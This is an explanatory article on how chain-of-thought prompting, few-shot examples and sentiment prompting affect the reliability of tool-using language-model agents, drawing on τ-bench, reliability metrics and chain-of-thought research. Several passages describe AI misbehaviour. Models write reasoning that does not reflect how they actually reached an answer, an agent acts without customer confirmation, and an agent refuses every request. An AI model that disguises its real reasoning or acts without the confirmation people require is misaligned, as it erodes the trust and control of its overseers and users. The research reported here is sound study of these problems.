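# Chain-of-thought, few-shot examples and sentiment prompting as ways to make language-model agents reliable

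## What are these prompts, and what makes an agent reliable?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and talks to a user until a task ends. Agents now edit code, manage databases and answer customers for airlines and shops. Developers who build an agent on a commercial model rarely have access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. But they control the prompt, the text the model receives before the user's first message, and much of the practical effort to make agents reliable goes into wording it.

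In chain-of-thought prompting, the developer asks the model to write intermediate reasoning before its answer or action. Few-shot examples are solved cases that the developer puts in the prompt for the model to follow. Sentiment prompting covers two different practices. Tone prompting means wording the instructions politely, rudely or emotionally, or including threats or rewards. Mood-aware prompting means telling the agent to recognise the user's emotional state and adapt its replies to it.

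Reliability is a stricter standard than average success. A reliable agent gets the right result again when it repeats a task, and also when a customer phrases the request differently or a tool returns an error.

### One request, from first message to database change

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop with a customer named Mia Li, who has a reservation to Los Angeles but would rather fly to San Francisco on the same day. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy and the current time, 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Her case depends on two of the policy's rules. Agents may not modify a basic economy reservation, and they may not cancel it if more than 24 hours have passed since booking.

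Mia Li asks for the change. The model cannot see her booking, so it calls a tool, `get_reservation_details`, with her reservation number. The database returns a record that lists the cabin as basic economy and the creation time as 6 p.m. on 14 May. The loop adds this record to the model's input, and the model generates its next step from the whole input. Her basic economy ticket can't be changed, but the booking is 21 hours old, so she can still cancel it within the next three hours. The model explains this and asks whether it should cancel the ticket and book a new one. It calls `cancel_reservation` only after she tells it to cancel, and the reservation's status in the database changes to "cancelled". The model can then search for flights and make a new booking.

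An agent can make mistakes even in this short exchange. It might miss the first rule and try to change a ticket it should leave alone, or misread the time stamp and refuse a cancellation the customer is entitled to. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o on similar shop tasks, they attributed about 55% to a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. In another 25%, the agent took the wrong kind of action, usually one that broke a rule. In the remaining 19%, it handled only part of a longer request.

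### The same request under five prompts

In the table below, every version of the prompt contains the airline's policy. Only the addition differs, and the wordings are illustrations.

| Prompt | Addition to the policy | Possible effect on Mia Li's case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | The model goes straight from the reservation record to a reply or tool call. |
| Chain-of-thought | "Before each reply or tool call, write down which rules apply and what follows from them." | The model spells out the cabin, the 21 hours and both rules before it offers anything. |
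| Few-shot example | A solved case: a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket bought three days ago. The agent looks up the booking, explains that it can neither change nor cancel it, and stops. | The model has a pattern to follow: look up, check, explain. It might also copy the refusal, which would be wrong for a ticket 21 hours old. |
| Tone | "Please be extremely careful. My job depends on this." | The model learns nothing new about tickets, rules or the customer. |
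| Mood-aware | "If the customer sounds upset, acknowledge it and adapt your replies." | Mia Li answers the bad news with a disappointed "Oh…", and the model expresses regret before it goes on. |

The last two are easy to confuse because both involve feelings. A tone prompt changes how the developer addresses the model, which the customer never sees, while a mood-aware prompt changes how the agent treats the customer, and the developer can write it in neutral language. Evidence that polite instructions raise a model's test scores would therefore not show whether sympathy towards an angry passenger helps the agent get the rebooking right, and the reverse is also true.

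For agents, chain-of-thought prompting often takes the form of ReAct, in which the model writes a "Thought" and then an "Action" at every step. Yao and colleagues tried ReAct with no solved cases in the prompt. They also gave some agents a separate "think" function, which did not help at the time. Developers train reasoning models to produce reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't request it, so "think step by step" is an instruction to do what these models already do.

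Few-shot examples can make test scores misleading if they include tasks from the test. *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard run by Princeton researchers for agents on these airline tasks, withdrew all results for a few-shot agent in December 2025 after test tasks were found among its worked examples. An agent with test tasks in its prompt can score well even if the examples don't help it with new tasks.

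When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The older GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6% on the airline tasks, apparently because it could not use the complicated rules even when it had them. Information in the prompt can therefore raise the success rate by more than twenty points if the model is able to apply it. Most of the additions in the table supply no such information, so any effect they have must come from changing how the model uses what it already has.

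### How τ-bench scores a conversation

τ-bench, the test from which Mia Li comes, recurs throughout research on agent reliability. An agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy, either at an airline (50 tasks, with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations) or at an online shop (115 tasks). GPT-4 plays the customer in the original version, as a cheap stand-in for a person. It receives a private instruction that sets out who the customer is and what he or she wants, and it sees the agent's messages but not the tool calls. The agent may take at most 30 actions.

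The scoring is strict and mechanical. A program compares the final database with the one correct final database for that task, and it searches the agent's messages for any facts that the customer needed. Both checks yield 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

One shop customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent can choose its own steps, but to pass it must make exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

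This design removes human judgement from the scoring, but it also leaves out much that customers care about. Mei Davis's instruction adds that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". An agent earns the same score whether it consoles her or ignores her sadness, provided the database and the two figures are correct. Mood-aware prompting can therefore affect a τ-bench score only indirectly, for instance by changing what the customer agrees to. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent could breach the policy by issuing the return without asking for confirmation and still score 1.

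Analyses of failure also show how much the database matters. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared runs by three models with reference solutions and counted surplus or missing actions. Actions that change the database made up 14–18% of all steps. Each surplus or missing change cut the odds of success by between 55% and 96%, depending on the model and the domain, while a surplus or missing lookup cut them by at most 19%. This difference is partly true by construction, since an extra cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state and an extra lookup does not. But it also matters to real passengers, for whom a wrongly cancelled flight is much worse than a redundant search.

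### Errors in the test itself

Cuadron and colleagues also checked the tasks by hand and listed corrections to 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys accepted only one of several outcomes the policy allowed. For example, one accepted a booking with no free bags but not the same booking with three. Other keys violated the policy. One required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only when the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. Another key had the same error with a $50 certificate. These two errors reward an agent for giving in to a complaint, which is a problem for any test of mood-aware prompting.

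The same audit also found that 31 of the 50 airline customer instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and the answer key accepted only one. An agent can then pass or fail by luck, and a consistency test can't separate that luck from the agent's own reliability.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors capped airline scores at about 70%. They repaired the answer keys, filled out the instructions, clarified the policies and ran the same models again, averaging three runs for each score. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 51.3% to 72.1%, and the reasoning model Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, moving from last of the three to first. A reported gain of five or ten points from a new prompt on the original airline tasks looks rather small beside the 34 points GPT-5 gained from repairs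 to the test.

The benchmark's successor also had problems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes one τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of the others. The agent made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the right state and correctly added 402 and 306 dollars to get 708. It was still marked as failing because the scoring program checked for 1,628, a total that included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

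### Success that repeats

Suppose the tasks are sound. An average success rate still leaves open whether the agent will manage a given task tomorrow, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for that purpose. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate runs of a task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, run each task $t$ a total of $n$ times, count the successes $c_t$, and work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ runs contains nothing but successes:

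$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\binom{c_t}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs and $k$ is 3, there are ten ways to pick three runs, and four of them avoid the failure, so the estimate is 0.4. Simply cubing the observed rate of 0.8 would give 0.512, and with so few runs that shortcut comes out too high on average.

The older, similar-looking metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several attempts and keep one that passes the tests. It doesn't suit tasks like cancelling a passenger's airline ticket, where the agent can't make several attempts and keep the best result.

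Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different measure, outcome consistency. For a task with observed success rate $p$, the results of single runs have variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

The score is 1 when all runs of a task end the same way and 0 when they split evenly. An agent's overall score is the average over tasks.

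Two imaginary agents that both succeed 70% of the time show why these measures matter. Agent A has a 0.7 chance of solving any task on each attempt, while Agent B always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@3 | 0.973 | 0.70 |
| pass^3 | 0.343 | 0.70 |
| pass^8 | 0.058 | 0.70 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 1 |

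Agent B is much easier to work with, because its operator can find out which requests it fails on and send those to a human, while Agent A may fail on anything. Yet Agent A scores far higher on pass@3. Real agents fall between the two. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of shop tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, as Agent A's is, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it solved some tasks nearly every time and succeeded only sometimes on many others.

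An agent that always fails also scores 1 on outcome consistency. In the online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser and colleagues publish their results, the weakest of 15 agents has an average success rate of 16.7% but an outcome consistency of 0.80. That is higher than most of the other agents' scores, including the 0.55 of an agent that succeeds three times as often. A prompt that made an agent refuse every request would raise its outcome consistency to 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that always fails scores 0.

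The consistency score also depends on the number of runs. Over five runs, Agent A's observed success rate on a task will often differ from 0.7 by chance, and the formula counts some of that variation as agreement between runs. Agent A's expected score is about 0.33, and it settles towards 0.16 only with many more runs. Rabanser and colleagues accept this because they want to describe the runs they observed, not infer a hidden rate. An earlier version of their formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results, so consistency figures from before the correction are too low.

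### Success that survives rewording

For changes of wording, Rabanser and colleagues compare success rates. They run every task in its original form, run it again in paraphrase, and divide:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate on paraphrases}}{\text{success rate on originals}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 60% to 51% has a prompt robustness of 0.85. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better on the paraphrases. Like consistency, the ratio can be high even for a weak agent. In the tracker's results for the 26 airline tasks without known errors, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, succeeds 20.5% of the time and has a perfect prompt robustness of 1.00. GPT-5.2 succeeds 60.3% of the time and scores 0.872, but it still handles well over twice as many reworded requests as Claude 3 Haiku. The ratio also compares only totals,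 so an agent that lost five tasks to the rewording and gained five others would still score 1.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, five for each task, imitating people typing in a hurry, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. One version of a question about the most recent census figure for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower was a lower-case fragment ending in "latest census pls". On τ-bench the simulated customer wrote this way for the whole conversation. The test varied the user's wording, so a high score does not show that an agent would be equally unaffected by a rewritten system prompt, which is where developers put their reasoning instructions, examples and appeals to emotion.

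### Fifteen models, run again and again

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which an assistant browses the web, reads files and runs code to answer factual questions. They ran each task five times. Where the model allowed it, they set to zero the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, so that any remaining differences came from the hardware and software. Operators who need a higher temperature are likely to see less consistency than the study reports.

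In separate runs, they used the paraphrases, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and injected faults. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refused connection, with up to three recovery attempts.

Success rates climbed steadily over the two years of model releases, but reliability improved much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall reliability score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results), and the way it is calculated probably explains some of its flatness. Most models already handled faults and format changes almost perfectly, which left little room to improve, and the weakest agents earned consistency points for failing consistently. But outcome consistency alone also did not rise dependably with newer models on both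 tests, and small models often matched or beat large ones on it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

Many models still do worse when a prompt is paraphrased. Prompt robustness in the tracker ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 across the 15 agents and separates them more clearly than the other robustness measures do. Surprisingly, an agent can recover from a server error but fail on a casually worded request. Most of the losses were on GAIA. The newest models lost little on τ-bench, perhaps because a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

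Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, although their reliability improved less than their success rate. One exception was consistency on τ-bench, where they had no significant advantage. The comparison is mostly between different models, which also differ in age, size and training, so it cannot show how asking a given model to think before it acts affects its reliability.

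## Why does step-by-step reasoning help, and on which tasks?

Chain-of-thought prompting is easiest to study on questions with one right answer, because no tool or customer can affect the result. Researchers ask a model the same questions with and without written steps and count the correct answers. The technique became popular in 2022, when Wei and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt and found that models that wrote out similar steps did much better at multi-step arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbol manipulation. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the solutions with the instruction "let's think step by step", which also worked. Because that instruction contains no method for a model to copy, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the explanation in the writing of steps itself in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

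### How written steps add computation

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before producing a token. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit because each new token joins the input, so the next pass through the layers can use the results already written.

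A school problem from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, shows the difference. Courtney counts 48 people, and Kelly objects that this overstates the true number by 20%. If Kelly is right, how many people were there? A model that has to answer at once must interpret "overstates", set up an equation and divide, all before it produces the first digit. The tempting shortcut of taking 20% off 48 gives 38.4, which is wrong. With written steps, the work splits up:

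1. Overstating by 20% means that 48 is 1.2 times the true number.
2. The true number is therefore 48 ÷ 1.2.
3. 48 ÷ 1.2 = 480 ÷ 12 = 40.

Each line needs only one small operation on the line before. A large model may well manage a sum this short without writing anything down. Tracking the order of five cups through a hundred swaps is harder, because each swap acts on the result of the previous one. With enough swaps, the sequence becomes too long for any fixed number of layers to process. A model that writes down the order after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time.

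Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe the process as

$$f^{0}(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x) \cdot f\big(f^{k}(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $f$ is the model's choice of the next token, and the dot means that this token joins the end of the text. They then proved how much the extra steps add for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the length $n$ of the input.

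| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can settle | The remainder when a long sum is divided by 2 |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more | No known reasoning problem |
| About $n$ | Anything that needs a fixed set of states and one update per input symbol | The order of five cups after $n$ swaps |
| About $n^2$ | Some searches through networks | Whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
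| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can imitate any computer program if it can write an unlimited number of steps. Li and colleagues used a different approach to show that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can if it writes $T$ steps. They also trained transformers on four tasks. The models needed no written steps for modular addition, which splits easily into parallel parts. On the other three tasks, including the composition of permutations (the cup problem), models without written steps needed many layers or failed, while models with steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

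These theorems are about what a model could compute on inputs of any length with the right weights, and they don't guarantee that training finds those weights. The limits on models without steps also rest on widely believed but unproved conjectures. Still, the theorems predict that steps should matter most on problems in which each operation depends on the one before.

### Content or extra computation?

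Step-by-step reasoning might help a model because of what the steps contain, or only because writing them gives the model extra passes through the network. Replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots, can separate these explanations because it keeps the passes but removes the intermediate results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) showed that filler can match real steps on certain tasks. Filler cannot replace real steps in general because dots record no results, so they let the model do more work in parallel but not perform a longer sequence of operations. Even with a very large number of dots, a transformer has the same theoretical limits as one that answers immediately.

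*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that early commercial models gained nothing from filler dots, but that newer ones gain from filler. It cites tests by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested filler such as number sequences and lists of animals on 13 recent models, which had to answer immediately. Accuracy on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code rose by up to 13 percentage points, though filler helped less than ordinary chain-of-thought. Some of the gain may not come from extra work on the question, since Qwen3-235B still improved in one multiplication test when the researchers prevented the filler from drawing on the question.

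Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether longer answers are more accurate when the reasoning stays the same. They sampled many answers to the same question from each of 25 models and paired short answers with ones that followed the same plan but had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra length did not help 13 reasoning models on a mathematics test, where the longer answers were 0.5 points less accurate. It did help a few other models, such as the older Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points on school arithmetic. When the longer answer did better, its extra text tended to contain checks, such as putting the result back into the equation. Restating and elaborating made no difference. In a separate experiment, wordier rewrites of the same steps typically added one to four points, and filler of the same length produced none of that gain when the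 researchers masked the numbers.

So most of the benefit seems to come from the content of the reasoning. Extra computation also helps somewhat in recent models, but asking for "more detailed reasoning" will probably help a developer little unless the model uses the extra text to calculate or check.

### Are the written steps the cause of the answer?

If a model can compute something useful while writing a row of dots, it can also do so while writing reasoning that has little to do with how it reaches the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested filler for this reason in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Reasoning is faithful if it represents the process that produced the answer, and a large gain from dots would suggest that important computation happens outside the written reasoning. They also cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. If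 the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a step, it probably didn't depend on that step.

Baherwani and colleagues cite several studies that found unfaithful reasoning. In work from 2023 to 2025 by Turpin, Lanham, Arcuschin, Chen and their colleagues, models often justified an answer that was already settled. In a 2026 study, Boppana and colleagues could read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. In the 48-people problem, a model that had memorized the answer from its training data might still write out the division, and the text would look the same as a real calculation.

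However, unfaithful reasoning is less likely when the model needs the steps to reach its answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that hard problems often force a model to put its reasoning into words. The expressivity results support them, since a model with too few layers can't track a hundred swaps without writing them down. The risk is greater on easy questions and matters of judgement, where the model could have answered without the text. A developer can use the written steps to guess why an answer went wrong, but should test the guess by changing the step and running the model again. The measured gains in accuracy still hold, because they count right answers whether or not the explanation is true.

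### Mathematics, logic and the equals sign

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, models scored 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without. Even that small gain overstates the benefit of chain-of-thought, since the models also did more computation when they wrote steps.

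The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and up to 41.6 points on the harder MATH. It brought little or no gain on commonsense and reading questions. On 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, only about a third of the comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit. Nearly half of the comparisons that did were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro.

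Even on MMLU, step-by-step reasoning helped mostly with mathematical questions. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. The equals sign is a crude marker, and a developer can't always use it in advance because it may appear only after the model has started to calculate. Still, the result shows that written steps added little when there was nothing to calculate.

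They also tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps more with planning or with execution. For the 48 people, the plan is a short program that divides 48 by 1.2, and execution is doing the division. In one version the model wrote the plan and gave the answer straight away, in another it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third a Python interpreter ran the plan. Working through the plan helped much more than just having one, especially in mathematics, and the interpreter did better still in most settings. Chain-of-thought is thus a weak substitute for a calculator, though it also works on problems that no calculator can solve. An agent that can run code needs it less for arithmetic.

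Exceptions include murder mysteries that require the model to combine motive, means and opportunity. The tests also predate most reasoning models, so they measure what the prompt adds to a model that doesn't reason by default.

### Higher averages, fewer perfect scores

A model can do better on average and still not give the right answer every time. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a June 2025 report from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues gave eight models 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They told the models to answer immediately without explanation, told them to "Think step by step", or added no instruction, and they asked each question 25 times with each prompt. Besides the average, they counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 runs (the same as pass^25), in at least 90% of them, and in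 a majority (51%).

Of the five non-reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained most on average from step-by-step prompting compared with immediate answers, at 13.5% and 11.7%. GPT-4o-mini's 4.4% gain was not statistically significant. When measured by perfect scores, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, by 10.1%. GPT-4o showed no significant change, and the other three got significantly worse, with a drop of 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

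Meincke and colleagues attribute this to greater variability, since written reasoning helps on hard questions but sometimes causes a mistake on an easy one. For example, if the chance of a right answer on an easy question falls from 99.9% to 98%, the average on that question barely changes, but the chance of 25 right answers in a row falls from about 98% to 60%. A hard question might improve from 20% to 60%, which raises the average a lot but still leaves almost no chance of 25 right answers in a row.

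Among the three reasoning models, average scores rose by only 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's perfect scores fell by 13.1%. The step-by-step prompt also made these models take 20–80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds per request. Non-reasoning models took 35–600% longer, usually adding 5 to 15 seconds.

Many of the non-reasoning models also wrote some reasoning when the prompt gave no instruction. Telling them to answer immediately suppressed this reasoning, so part of the measured gain may reflect harm from that instruction. Developers who have never told a model to skip its reasoning will probably gain less from adding "Think step by step". The questions all come from one difficult science test, so the balance between improving answers to hard questions and spoiling answers to easy ones could differ on other tasks.

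### Does a longer chain absorb a change of wording?

A model that reasons at length might recover from a confusing phrase, or it might misread the phrase once and build everything on the mistake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, approached this mathematically. They treat each reasoning step as a function $f$ of the model's previous state $h$ and the question $x$, and assume that small differences cannot grow without limit:

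$$\|\Delta f\| \le \gamma\,\|\Delta h\| + C\,\|\Delta x\|$$

Here $\Delta$ marks the difference between two versions of the same quantity, $\gamma$ limits how much of a difference carries over from one step to the next, and $C$ limits how much enters afresh from the question, which the model consults at every step. If a change of wording shifts the question by $\delta$, the state after $K$ steps shifts by at most

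$$\|\delta\|\,\big(L + (A-L)\,\gamma^K\big), \qquad L = \frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $A$ is the largest relative shift after the first step. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the term with $\gamma^K$ approaches zero as the chain gets longer, leaving only $L$ in the brackets. Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps reduce the effect of a change in the input, but that even an infinite chain cannot remove it.

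The second part is plausible because the altered question stays in view throughout, although an upper limit can't prove that some effect must remain. The first part conflicts with the model's definitions. The formula falls with $K$ only if $A$ is larger than $L$, and $L$ is at least as large as $C$. But every chain starts from the same empty state, so the first step can shift by at most $C\|\delta\|$, which means $A$ is no larger than $C$. The limit therefore rises with the number of steps, and the theory gives no firm reason to expect longer chains to be more robust.

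The paper's experiments tested four models on the same questions under many different prompts and measured how much the answers varied, with 0 meaning that every prompt led to the same answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.366 on MATH, and a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.158. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 0.467 and 0.371. The reasoning version also solved more of the MATH problems (64.8% against 45.8%), and a model that is usually right has less room to vary. The comparison suggests that training in reasoning makes a model less sensitive to its prompt, but it can't show that longer chains are the cause.

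### Where reasoning makes answers worse

People sometimes perform worse when they put their thoughts into words. For example, witnesses who describe a face may then find it harder to recognise. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks of this kind from psychology and tried them on language models. They expected written steps to do harm where the human difficulty comes from the limits of language or a habit of looking for simple rules, which models may share. They did not expect harm where it comes from something specific to people, such as a small working memory. GPT-4o's results followed this pattern:

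| Task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar, after 15 examples | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Pick out a face seen before | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles, with exceptions to the obvious rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spot a logical contradiction (one of three datasets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge when water reaches the rim of a tilted cup | 38% | 40% |
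| Choose the best of four apartments, with a clear winner | 80% | 87% |

The vehicle task is the clearest example of written reasoning making a model less accurate. One feature predicted the label about 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, and the model received the correct label after every guess. GPT-4o usually labelled all ten vehicles correctly by the second or third round without written reasoning, but got stuck at about eight with it, apparently because it kept returning to the general rule even though the correct labels were in its input.

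Unlike GPT-4o's score on the grammar task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose slightly, from 65.9% to 67.7%. The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares the reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it also reflects other differences between the two. The 2024 version reports no harm on the three tasks where Liu and colleagues did not expect any, but the version published in 2025 describes the effects there as mixed. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, often failed to give any answer to the apartment question after reasoning about it. The comparison with human psychology helps identify risky tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict what a particular model will do.

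More reasoning can also create more chances for error. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, peaks and then falls. One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes to Wu and colleagues, is that every step carries some risk of a mistake. Stronger models need fewer steps, so their best length is shorter. The harm is greatest on questions that a model can answer immediately. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of simple operations on characters, Qwen3.6-27B, given one example, scored 0.819 with its reasoning mode on and 0.899 with it off. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning on commonsense questions helped models understand what a speaker meant, but led them away from a correct first answer on some trick questions.

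Step-by-step reasoning can also fail on problems unlike the training data. A transformer could in principle carry out any suitable procedure in writing, but a particular model must have learned the procedure or be able to work it out. The transformers that solved the cup problem had trained on large amounts of data for that task. On an unfamiliar problem, a model may write steps that resemble a familiar solution but do not apply, and each mistaken step then becomes input for the next. This may partly explain weak results in planning. According to *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), Stechly and colleagues found that additional reasoning made planning worse when the model had nothing to check its steps against. An external check would at least stop an error from carrying through the rest of the chain.

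### Reasoning that breaks the required format

Step-by-step reasoning can make a correct answer unusable. Programs that read a model's output often expect JSON, a format with strict rules about brackets, quotation marks and commas, and a sentence of reasoning in the wrong place makes the whole output invalid. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested spatial reasoning at six levels, the last of which required models to describe the contents of a household as a JSON graph. Under a step-by-step prompt, the share of valid JSON fell in 11 of 13 models, and Mistral-7B's fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. The models probably used part of a limited number of tokens on reasoning and had too few left for the JSON. But on questions about viewpoint, the same kind of prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7%, so turning reasoning off to protect the format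 could lose a large gain on other tasks.

Step-by-step reasoning can also make models worse at following other formal instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of 13 of them. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by only 0.4 points. In many of the failures, the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. In some cases, though, reasoning helped a model produce valid JSON. This need not conflict with the spatial test, because planning a structure can help if the plan stays out of the final output and leaves enough room for it.

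Many reasoning models separate their reasoning from the answer by writing it in a marked block that software can remove, but this solves only part of the problem. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights and prompts, and removed the reasoning before scoring. With reasoning on, scores still fell by 0.55 to 3.52 points. Performance improved by an average of 5.3 points on requirements that involve counting or coordinating parts of a text, but fell by 8.5 on those that depend on exact wording or punctuation. Longer final answers explained much of the loss, which shrank to about two points among answers of similar length. Three of four models from another family, Hunyuan, gained slightly overall but showed the same split between types of requirement.

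Although average scores changed little when reasoning was turned on, between 10% and 20% of the prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Qwen3-14B lost only about half a point overall, but 5.4% of all prompts went from pass to fail and 4.8% from fail to pass.

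## Does reasoning before acting make agents more consistent?

An agent gets most of its information as it works, so it can't do all its reasoning at the start, as a model can when an exam question contains everything it needs. Mia Li's agent, for example, could not have worked out before its first tool call that she has a basic economy ticket. A test of whether reasoning before each action makes an agent more consistent should keep the model the same and change only how it reasons. Rabanser and colleagues mostly did not do this.

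### A tool that only records a thought

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran such a test in 2025. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* describes a tool with a single text field called "thought". When the model calls the tool, the program only adds the text to the log. The text stays in the model's input, so the model can use it at later steps. Extended thinking, Claude's built-in reasoning mode, takes place before the model starts its response, whereas the tool lets the model stop partway through a series of tool calls and reason about what it has just received.

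Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the τ-bench airline tasks with extended thinking, with the think tool alone, with the think tool plus a prompt explaining how to use it, and with none of these. The table shows pass^k, the chance that the model succeeds in all k runs of a task.

| Airline tasks | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
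| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.254 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| Think tool and prompt | 0.584 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.356 | 0.340 |

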